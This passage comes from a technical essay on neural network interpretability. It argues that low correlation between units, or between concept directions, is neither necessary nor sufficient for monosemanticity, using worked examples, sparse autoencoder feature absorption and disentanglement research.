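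The step works for every allowed $X$ only if $D$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means all concept directions have the same length. It also works for a particular $X$ that mixes only concepts whose directions are equally long. If each input contains exactly one concept and no two inputs share a concept, $Z^\top Z$ is diagonal, though its entries may be in a different order from those of $D$.

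The assumption of equal lengths can fail even in the toy model this setting comes from. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network with fewer dimensions than concepts, and it gave the most important concepts directions of length 1 and the rest length 0. With one concept of each kind, $D$ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal, and the same $X$ gives a normalised correlation of −1.

The derivation also concerns the wrong matrix for anyone interested in units, since $Z^\top Z$ has one row per input. For units, suppose that the concepts are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance matrix of the units is then

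$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = \sigma^2\, W W^\top$$

$WW^\top$ has one row per unit, while $W^\top W$ has one row per concept, and either can be diagonal when the other is not. For example, the concept directions (1, 1) and (2, −2) are perpendicular, so $W^\top W$ is diagonal. But $WW^\top$ has 5 on its diagonal and −3 off it, so the units have a correlation of −0.6.

In a corrected version of the argument, a layer's units are uncorrelated if the layer has as many units as concepts, the concept directions are perpendicular and equally long, and the concepts are independent with equal variance. But the proxy needs the converse, an inference from uncorrelated units to the concept directions. The argument also doesn't show whether those directions lie along the axes of single units, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a separate, stricter property called being basis-aligned.

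### Two concepts rotated by 45 degrees

Let $a$ be 1 for text in French and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 for text about cooking and 0 otherwise. Each concept occurs in half of all inputs, independently of the other. Two units read them as

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The table leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't affect the correlation.

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $a-b$ |
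|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| French weather report | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| English recipe | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| English weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages of the last two columns are 1 and 0. For every input, at least one of the two values equals its average, so every product of deviations is zero and the units are uncorrelated. The general formula agrees:

$$\mathrm{cov}(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{var}(a) - \mathrm{var}(b)\big) = 0$$

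The concept directions don't overlap either. French has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and cooking has $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and their dot product is zero.

Both units are nevertheless polysemantic. The first rises by the same amount for French as for cooking, so its activation is the same on a French weather report as on an English recipe. The second rises for French and falls by the same amount for cooking, so its activation is the same on a French recipe as on an English weather report. A layer with one unit for French and one for cooking would also have zero unit correlation and zero direction overlap, so neither measure can distinguish the two layers.

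This example generalises. If the concepts have different variances, dividing each by its standard deviation before adding and subtracting makes the units uncorrelated again, and the directions stay perpendicular. The concepts needn't be independent, because any covariance between $a$ and $b$ cancels in the formula. Adding a constant to the second unit so that it never goes negative leaves the centred correlation at zero, although the uncentred correlation rises to 0.67.

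Training can produce such mixtures. Elhage and colleagues found that when two concepts tended to occur together and a toy network had room for only one, it stored $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. These two directions are the pair's principal components, which are found by repeatedly choosing the direction with the most remaining variance, perpendicular to those already chosen. Readings along principal components are always uncorrelated.

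### Five concepts in two units

In the rotated example, a better choice of axes would give each concept its own unit. With more concepts than units, no choice of axes can do this. The toy network that stored five concepts in two dimensions is an example. When the concepts were equally important and each was present in 5% of inputs, Elhage and colleagues found that it arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1 and the first lies along unit A, the weights are:

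| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Concept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The squares in each row add up to 2.5, and the products of the two rows add up to 0. Therefore

$$WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and if the concepts are independent with equal variance, the units are uncorrelated. The uncentred correlation is zero as well, because the five directions add up to zero. Both results also hold if every input contains exactly one of the five concepts, which is the case that Yan and colleagues assume. Yet unit A responds to all five concepts and unit B to four.

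For each concept, the interference from the others is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = w_i^\top W W^\top w_i - 1 = 2.5 - 1 = 1.5$$

Elhage and colleagues note that when this value reaches 1, other concepts can together activate a concept's direction as strongly as the concept itself does. Direction overlap does reveal the problem here, since the cosines are 0.31 for neighbouring concepts and −0.81 for the others. But computing these cosines requires already knowing the concept directions or having an SAE that recovered them.

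A similar arrangement appears in real text. Prieto and colleagues recorded which words occur in each of about 1.6 million chunks of WikiText-103, a standard text dataset. Neighbouring months tend to occur together, and the first two principal components of the twelve month words place them around a circle. If the months were evenly spaced, a unit reading either component would respond to at least ten of them, positively to some and negatively to others, but the two units would still be uncorrelated. This example is less clear-cut than the pentagon, because one could argue that a unit separating winter from summer represents the single concept of season. Still, it shows that uncorrelated readings of real data need not match the words people use to describe those data.

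### Why correlation can't choose the axes

Both examples reflect a general fact about whitening, a standard operation that makes data uncorrelated. One subtracts the average $\mu$ from the activation vectors and multiplies them by a matrix $V$ that satisfies $V^\top V = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The covariance matrix of the result is the identity. If one then applies any rotation $Q$, it stays the same:

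$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q\,V(z - \mu)\big) = Q\, I\, Q^\top = I$$

So removing correlation determines a representation only up to a rotation. In a layer with $d$ units, a rotation has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, which is 1 for two units and 130,816 for 512. Even if one rotation gives monosemantic units, almost all the others mix the concepts, and the units are uncorrelated under every rotation.

Researchers in signal processing have long worked with this limitation. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) aims to recover hidden signals from mixtures of them, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. De Lathauwer explains in *Algebraic methods after prewhitening* that whitening finds the mixing matrix only up to a rotation, and that one has to estimate the rotation from higher-order statistics, which involve products of more than two values.

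The example of French and cooking shows why such statistics can help. With their averages subtracted, the two mixed units take the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) use the same four points in *Independent Component Analysis* to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. Whenever one variable is nonzero, the other is zero, so the average of $u^2v^2$ is 0, whereas it would be ¼ if the two were independent. Correlation does not detect this dependence because it uses only the average of $uv$, which is 0 in both cases.

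### Non-Gaussian concepts and sparsity

ICA chooses the axes by looking for readings that are as far from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution as possible. Adding independent variables usually makes the result more Gaussian, so a unit that mixes concepts should look more Gaussian than one that reads a single concept. One measure of this is kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3\,(\mathbb{E}[y^2])^2$$

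After rescaling to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a concept present in half of all inputs has an excess kurtosis of −2, while the mixed units $u$ and $v$ have an excess kurtosis of −1. For two concepts that each occur in 1% of inputs, a clean unit has an excess kurtosis of 95 and a mixed one 47.5. Rare concepts are thus strongly non-Gaussian, so ICA could find the right rotation even though the units are uncorrelated under every rotation.

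This fails if the concepts are Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance have a joint distribution that looks the same from every angle, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data. Hyvärinen and Oja show that ICA works only if at most one source is Gaussian. The basic method also assumes that the sources are independent and that there are as many recordings as sources, so it can't separate the pentagon's five concepts.

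Sparse autoencoders relax the last condition by allowing more latents than dimensions and requiring that few are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) compared them with methods that guarantee uncorrelated readings, using 150 units from each method on Pythia-70M. Each unit's score was the correlation between its actual activations and those a language model predicted from an explanation of the unit.

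SAE latents scored far higher than principal components in the early layers, even though principal components are uncorrelated and perpendicular by construction. ICA also usually produces uncorrelated readings, but it chooses a rotation as well. It did about as well as the SAE in layer 4. In the final layer, the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that explanations based on input text may suit those layers poorly.

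A second experiment supports the idea that sparsity matters. The larger Pythia-410M had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right name depends on the previous sentence. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a version of the text with a different name, then measured how closely the model's output matched its output for that version. They needed to replace fewer SAE latents than principal components to get the same effect. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

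These results suggest that low correlation is not sufficient for monosemanticity, because the principal components were uncorrelated and still scored poorly. But these scores, like DAME, are only indirect evidence of how many concepts a unit represents.

### Non-negative activations

Forbidding negative activations also prevents rotation. If two inputs have the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the negative number breaks the rule. Only swapping the axes keeps all the values non-negative.

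Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, apply this to contrastive learning, which trains an image encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The first author, Yifei Wang, is also one of Yan's co-authors. The paper proves that any training objective that depends only on the similarity between pairs of vectors leaves the solution free to rotate, since

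$$(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(x')) = f(x)^\top R^\top R f(x') = f(x)^\top f(x')$$

for every rotation $R$. Adding a ReLU at the end of the encoder removes this freedom under certain conditions. The theorem assumes that the images come from a set of hidden classes, that the encoder has as many units as there are classes, and that each class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. The solution is then unique apart from the order and scale of the units, and each unit's activation reflects the probability of one class.

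In experiments with the non-negativity constraint, about 90% of the units were zero on any given image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. The non-negative units were also less correlated with one another, and the images that activated each unit were more alike. Lower correlation therefore accompanied greater monosemanticity here, but non-negativity can account for both. The ten best units scored 5.93 with the constraint and 0.79 without it on a measure of how much information each unit carries that the others do not, but the averages over all units were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.47.

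*Beyond Interpretability* measured monosemanticity more directly on ImageNet-100, a collection of images from 100 classes. For each unit, it took the images that activated the unit and calculated the share belonging to their most common class. The average was 1.0% for ordinary contrastive learning, 7.2% for an SAE trained on the same encoder, and 12.3% for non-negative contrastive learning. A unit that was active on every image would score about 1%, so the ordinary units were no more class-specific than that. The other two averages are clearly higher, but far below the 100% that would mean one class per unit. Some units could score low because they respond to a property that several classes share, such as fur.

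Non-negativity prevents rotation, but it doesn't stop two concepts from sharing a unit. Suppose each input contains at most one of four concepts. Unit A fires on Arabic script and on HTTP requests, and unit B fires on French and on recipes. They never fire together, so their uncentred correlation is zero. If each concept occurs in 1% of inputs, the centred correlation is −0.02. Both units are polysemantic, even though they are sparse, non-negative and almost uncorrelated.

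The theorem excludes this case by requiring as many units as classes. A language model that represents more concepts than it has neurons doesn't meet that requirement, and neither does an SAE with too few latents. For SAEs, this counterexample is more serious than the 45-degree rotation, because their latents are already sparse and non-negative.

### Labelled concepts

Researchers who know which concepts they want can use labels to choose the rotation. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), Chen, Bei and Rudin whiten a layer of an image classifier and then rotate it so that images of each labelled concept activate a chosen axis as strongly as possible:

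$$\max_{Q} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^\top\, \psi(x) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^\top Q = I$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the whitened activation vector, $X_j$ contains $n_j$ images of concept $j$, and $q_j$ is the axis assigned to that concept. The method replaces an existing normalisation step and needs one extra pass through the training data. In four scene classifiers, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

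When the researchers applied this to a late layer, the ten images with the highest activations on the "airplane" axis all showed airplanes. In an early layer, the top ten images showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The axis represented a visual pattern common in airplane pictures, probably because early layers can't represent the full concept. So even with labels, an axis may represent something other than the intended concept.

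Chen and colleagues also compared the similarity of images from different concepts with that of images from the same concept. The ratio of the first to the second averaged 0.35 with concept whitening and 0.94 in a standard network. The lower ratio indicates that the concepts became easier to separate, but not that they lie along the axes, because a rotation leaves these similarities unchanged. The images with the highest activations are better evidence of alignment with the axes. The labels fix only the axes assigned to labelled concepts, so the remaining axes can still rotate among themselves.

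### What disentanglement research found

Researchers studying disentanglement faced the same problem before monosemanticity became a common topic. They aim to learn a representation in which each coordinate corresponds to one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or position. Many methods tried to do this by making the coordinates statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

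Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independent coordinates don't necessarily each represent a single factor. For any two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$ while making every coordinate of $f(z)$ depend on every factor. Because the distribution is the same, the coordinates of $f(z)$ are also independent. Nobody can tell from unlabelled data alone whether $z$ or $f(z)$ contains the true factors, because both can generate the same observations.

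For Gaussian factors with equal variance, a rotation is such a function. For other distributions, one can transform each factor to make it Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the transform. The results on ICA still hold because ICA assumes linear mixing. With non-linear mixing, non-Gaussianity alone is not enough to identify the axes.

The theorem concerns learning without any assumptions about the model or the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, stresses that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

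Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. They used six methods, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

They also checked whether independence between coordinates predicted disentanglement. Their measure, the total correlation of a fitted Gaussian distribution, depends only on the matrix $R$ of Pearson correlations:

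$$TC = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \det R$$

This measure is zero when all the coordinates are uncorrelated. Across the trained models, it had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores, so it was not useful for picking out good models. This is close to a direct test of unit correlation as a proxy for monosemanticity, because the true factors are known. One of the disentanglement scores, modularity, measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor, which is almost the definition of monosemanticity.

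Most of the methods did not produce uncorrelated representations. During training, the models add random noise to their coordinates, and the methods reduced the correlation between these noisy values. But researchers normally use the values without noise, and the correlation between those generally rose as regularisation became stronger. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance between the noise-free values and kept their correlation low. But no method, including DIP-VAE-I, was consistently better at disentanglement than the others.

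The models had only ten coordinates and learned from simple images, so the results may not carry over to language models. But they show that unit correlation can fail as a practical guide when the true factors are known, and not only in examples built to make it fail.

Later theorems identify the factors by adding assumptions. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, considers decoders made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, and factors whose distribution is a mixture of several Gaussians. The main assumptions rule out symmetries, for example by requiring that no linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, turns the mixture into itself. Unlabelled data then determine the factors up to a linear change of coordinates and a shift, so the factors may still be rotated. To identify the individual axes, Wu must also assume that the factors are independent within each Gaussian. The theorem also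 requires as many observed dimensions as factors, so it doesn't cover superposition.

### Do neurons have special axes?

Supporters of the proxy can reply that a trained network's activations can't be rotated freely, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes a privileged basis and argue that this makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons. The gates in Llama's MLP layers single out the axes in a similar way. If training reliably puts concepts on these axes, the 45-degree rotation may be mathematically possible but rare in practice.

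Several studies support the first part of this reply. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that when researchers randomly rotated a layer of an image classifier and retrained the network, it could not undo the rotation and lost significant accuracy. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks whose activation functions single out directions other than the usual axes. The representations aligned with those directions, which suggests that the activation function causes the alignment. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), describes the effect as a tendency.

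Evidence is mixed on whether separately trained networks settle on the same axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The networks' neurons matched better than randomly rotated axes did, and the match weakened gradually as the rotation increased. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* found so much variation between networks that it argues against a common set of neurons. The two findings are compatible if the neurons match better than chance but not closely.

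None of this shows that the preferred axes correspond to single concepts, because activations can cluster around a neuron's axis even if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features align with it. The reply may therefore work for the rotated pair, but not for the pentagon, which has more concepts than units, or for two concepts that share a sparse unit.

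A more direct test would whiten one layer's activations while keeping the axes as close as possible to the original neurons, and then apply many random rotations. Every version would have zero correlation between units. If human judges or labelled concepts showed the unrotated units to be much more monosemantic than the rotated ones, the network's original axes would carry information about monosemanticity that correlation does not measure. Supporters of the measure would still have to show that, among layers with their original axes, those with lower correlation have more monosemantic units.

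## Can monosemantic units be correlated?

Monosemantic units can be correlated, so low correlation is not necessary for monosemanticity either. Two units that each track one concept perfectly are exactly as correlated as their concepts are in the data. Texts about Christmas often mention December, and every text about dogs is also about mammals, so monosemantic units for these concepts have to be correlated. If a change to the network removes the correlation, at least one of the units must have become a worse detector of its concept.

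### Concepts that never occur together

The proxy works best if each input has exactly one concept, as Yan and colleagues assume, because clean units for different concepts then have an uncentred correlation of zero. If activations can't be negative, a correlation of zero also proves that two units never fire together, because the products of their activations can't cancel out. The activations that Yan and colleagues recorded in Llama come from a linear map and can be negative, so a correlation of zero doesn't prove this for them.

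The centred correlation isn't zero even in this ideal case. Suppose that $k$ concepts are equally likely and that each input has exactly one. A clean unit is on for a share $1/k$ of inputs, and no two units are ever on together, so

$$r = \frac{0 - \frac{1}{k^2}}{\frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This gives −1 for two concepts, −0.11 for ten and −0.001 for a thousand. The correlation is negative because the activations always add up to 1, so one unit can rise only if another falls. A decorrelation penalty that sums the squares of all off-diagonal correlations would equal $k/(k-1)$, which is 2 for two concepts and stays above 1 for any number of concepts. A penalty on centred correlations could therefore never reach zero in a layer of perfectly clean units, although the correlation of any one pair becomes negligible when $k$ is large.

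### A concept within a concept

Hierarchies break the assumption of exclusive concepts completely, because the narrower concept never occurs without the broader one. Suppose that 20% of texts mention a mammal and 5% mention a dog. Each clean unit is 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. Both are on in 5% of texts, so their covariance is 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.04, and

$$r = \frac{0.04}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80}\,\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.46$$

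The uncentred correlation is 0.50. Both units are perfectly monosemantic, yet they are about as correlated as units A and B in the first example, where one unit mixed French with cooking.

When the parent and child concepts are both rare, their correlation is close to $\sqrt{q/p}$, where $p$ is the share of inputs in which the parent occurs and $q$ is the share in which the child occurs. Making both concepts rarer by the same factor therefore hardly changes the correlation. A child that is a tenth as common as its parent has a correlation of about 0.32 with it, whether the parent occurs in 1% of inputs or in one in a million.

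### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders often fail to learn such a pair cleanly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a fault they call feature absorption, in which the latent for a broad concept does not fire on some inputs where it should. A latent for a narrower concept fires instead, and its decoder direction includes the broader concept's direction.

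Their proof shows why training favours it. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the parent and the child, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent reads the input along $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and writes $f_1$. The child latent reads along $f_2$ and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both concepts are present, the parent latent's activation is $1-\delta$ and the child latent's is 1, which gives

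$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the activations falls as $\delta$ rises. In the example of mammals and dogs, its average falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Full absorption therefore lowers the loss of an SAE that penalises this sum. Many SAEs fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. The child latent then has to fire at 1.41 and the average falls only to 0.22, but absorption still lowers the loss. Unlike absorption, the mixing that a low L0 causes improves reconstruction, which is why training favours it.

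Full absorption has opposite effects on unit correlation and direction overlap:

| | Clean latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammal texts on which the parent latent fires | 100% | 75% |
| Unit correlation, centred | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Unit correlation, uncentred | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cosine between decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

Absorption looks like an improvement when measured by unit correlation, although the parent latent no longer fires on texts about dogs. Direction overlap is the better warning sign here. Unit correlation can be even more misleading when absorption is partial. The covariance of the two latents is $0.04 - 0.0475\,\delta$, so they are uncorrelated when $\delta$ is about 0.84, even though the parent latent then fires at only 16% of its normal strength on texts about dogs.

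Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four perpendicular concepts and an SAE with four latents. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer concepts could occur only together with the common one, the SAE learned full absorption for that pair, and the other two latents were unaffected. Weaker absorption also appeared when the rarer concept occurred without the common one 5% of the time. The common concept's latent then had an activation of 1.00 when that concept occurred alone and 0.67 when both were present.

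They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2b. One latent in a public SAE for layer 3 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on the word "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier found for "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly as the first latent would, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" dropped sharply. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

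Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their counts are probably too low, because they include only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly activates in its place. The cosine of 0.12 suggests that direction overlap is a weaker warning in practice than the table's 0.71 would imply, because the table assumes that the child latent writes both concepts with equal strength.

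Low unit correlation can also result from feature splitting, a harmless change in which a wider SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where the narrower latents together cover roughly the same inputs as the broad one and hardly ever fire together. Chanin and colleagues found such a pair for words that start with L, with one latent for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter, both easy to interpret. An absorbed parent and its child also never fire together, so unit correlation can't distinguish absorption from splitting.

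Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which several children collapse into one shared direction. Suppose that an SAE pays a cost $\lambda$ for each active latent and that an input contains $k$ related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$. A single fruit latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2$ for each fruit, where $\alpha$ measures how far a fruit departs from the shared direction. The single latent is cheaper when

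$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This collapse also removes correlation, because several latents that fired together become one. The remaining latent is polysemantic unless fruit counts as a single concept.

### When overlapping directions help

Direction overlap has a similar problem, because a network can benefit from giving related concepts similar directions. Prieto and colleagues studied this with their WikiText-103 data, in which each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. Every word is a known concept. They trained a small network to compress this list $f$ into $m$ dimensions and rebuild it. The network's estimate for word $i$ is

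$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j) f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. Researchers usually treat it as noise that the ReLU and a negative bias have to remove. But if word $j$ tends to occur with word $i$, its presence is evidence for word $i$, and a positive overlap lets the network use that evidence. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

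The effect is clearest when two words always occur together. A network with one dimension can give both words a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so that each contributes 0.5 to its own estimate and 0.5 to the other's. Both estimates are then 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, so the overlap causes no error even though the cosine between the directions is 1. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for perpendicular directions of length 1, so weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the overlapping solution.

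Real words don't occur together so reliably, but the trained networks still used the overlap. The band name "Beatles" and its members' surnames were too rare to get nearly separate dimensions. When one of these words appeared alone in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether the word occurred. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". In similar passages without the band's name, the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed most of the false evidence, so the two ways of handling interference can work together.

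With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as the months do in the data, and seasonal words lay near the months in which they are common, so "December" raised the estimate for "Christmas". If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions almost cancelled. No two month directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

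This overlap disappears when the network has enough room. In a simpler experiment with twelve concepts whose correlations form a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the directions in a circle, networks with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs, and a network with twelve gave each concept its own dimension. In the text data, the month directions became nearly perpendicular at a size where the Roman numeral directions still overlapped. The words co-occurred equally often at every network size. Direction overlap can therefore differ between two layers because one has more room for a group of concepts, even if individual units track those concepts equally well in both.

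Overlap can also come from something other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of two US cities, using data in which no pair of cities was correlated. The network learned the cities' coordinates, so its representations formed a map in which nearby cities were close together, even though they didn't occur together more often than distant ones.

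These networks are much simpler than language models, and they use the same weights to compress and rebuild the data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that it is an open question whether larger networks mostly filter interference or exploit it.

### Correlated concepts that stay perpendicular

Elhage and colleagues tested networks on pairs of concepts that always occurred together but varied independently in strength. When a network had to store two such pairs in two dimensions, it made the directions within each pair perpendicular. Two dimensions had no room for this with three pairs, so the network placed the members of each pair side by side. When the members of a pair never occurred together, the network gave them opposite directions.

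A larger network stored two groups of ten concepts in ten dimensions. Concepts in the same group always occurred together and had nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlap was between concepts from different groups. Clean units for these concepts would be most correlated where the directions overlap least. The reverse holds for the exclusive pairs, whose clean units never fire together but whose directions have a cosine of −1, the largest possible overlap in absolute terms.

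The difference from the text experiments probably comes from how much information the concepts share. In Elhage and colleagues' data, knowing that two concepts are both present does not reveal which is stronger, so a network loses that information if it gives them the same direction. Prieto and colleagues point out that every principal component carries substantial variance in that set-up, whereas in real text a small number of components captures much of the variation. Concepts in real text can therefore share directions with little loss of information. However, Elhage and colleagues saw correlated pairs merge when concepts became more common. None of three pairs merged when the concepts were present in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three did at about 25% or more.

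### Related concepts and hierarchies

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features overlap. Incidental interference occurs when a network reuses dimensions for unrelated concepts that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference reflects a real relation between concepts. In the paper's illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis.

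The cosines are −0.5 within the triangle, −1 between heads and tails, and 0 between the two games. The average absolute cosine over the ten pairs is 0.25. A unit that reads the direction for "rock" and applies a ReLU would respond only to rock, as long as only one of the five concepts is present. Five such units, one per direction, could all be monosemantic. The average would also be 0.25 if the same five directions stood for unrelated concepts, so we can't tell from it whether the overlap is structural or incidental.

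Based on work by Park and colleagues, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a criterion called conditional orthogonality, under which directions at different levels of a hierarchy should be perpendicular, while those at the same level may overlap. "Dog" could overlap with "cat" but not with "mammal". Standard SAEs failed to reproduce this structure in the paper's tests on artificial hierarchies. An SAE that chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next, did better.

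Measurements on real models appear consistent with this standard, even though related concepts can have a high cosine. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The difference between the child's vector and the parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent. The vector for "dog" is roughly the vector for "mammal" plus a perpendicular part specific to dogs, and a cosine of 0.72 means the two parts are about equally long.

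The sign of the overlap between siblings also depends on which vectors one compares. The paper gives a cosine of about −0.30 between the specific parts of two siblings. If all the parts have typical lengths, the complete vectors for "dog" and "cat" would have a cosine of about 0.37. An SAE latent that fires on dogs and writes the complete vector has absorbed "mammal", since it leaves nothing for the parent latent to add. It is still a monosemantic dog detector. Its overlap with the parent is a fault if one wants it to write only what distinguishes dogs from other mammals, but not if one wants it to write everything the model represents about dogs.

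This geometry may result from co-occurrence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often in text. They proved that, under this condition, the main axes of a set of word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted model predicts that the dot product between two words' vectors shrinks to 29% of its value with each extra step between the words in the tree. They found the expected pattern in word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score the next token. To the extent that this explanation holds, the overlap between concept directions reflects how often words occur near each other in the text.

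### Training coordinates to be independent

The hierarchy example suggests that a network under pressure to remove correlation may do so by learning worse units, and disentanglement research provides evidence that this happens. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images with known factors, after making some of those factors correlated. They compare the problem to foot length and body height, which vary together in most data, though a person can easily imagine changing only one.

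The models that Träuble and colleagues studied assume that their coordinates are independent. If one coordinate tracked height and another tracked foot length, such a model would overestimate how common tall people with tiny feet are, because it would multiply the separate probabilities of the two traits. It would therefore fit the data worse than a model whose coordinates mixed height and foot length. The researchers prove that when the true factors are correlated and the transformation between factors and coordinates is smooth, a model with independent coordinates can match the data perfectly only if it entangles the factors.

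In one dataset, they correlated an object's size with its viewing angle. They then measured how hard the two factors were to separate in the learned coordinates, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. Under the strongest correlation, the pair scored 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. The pair's score fell to 0.26 and 0.13 with weaker correlations and to 0.08 with none. Correlation raised the score much less in the other two datasets for which they report these scores.

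In the best of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated version, one coordinate roughly followed the sum of size and angle, and another roughly followed their difference, as in the 45-degree rotation of French and cooking. Using labels for just 100 images, the researchers corrected much of the mixing, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often produced perfect disentanglement scores, even without labels for which factor had changed.

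*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) argues that earlier methods confused disentanglement with statistical independence. It replaces independence with the weaker requirement that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. Height and foot size can meet this requirement, since tall people can have small feet, but hierarchical concepts can't, because a text that mentions a dog also mentions a mammal.

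### Comparing correlation with co-occurrence

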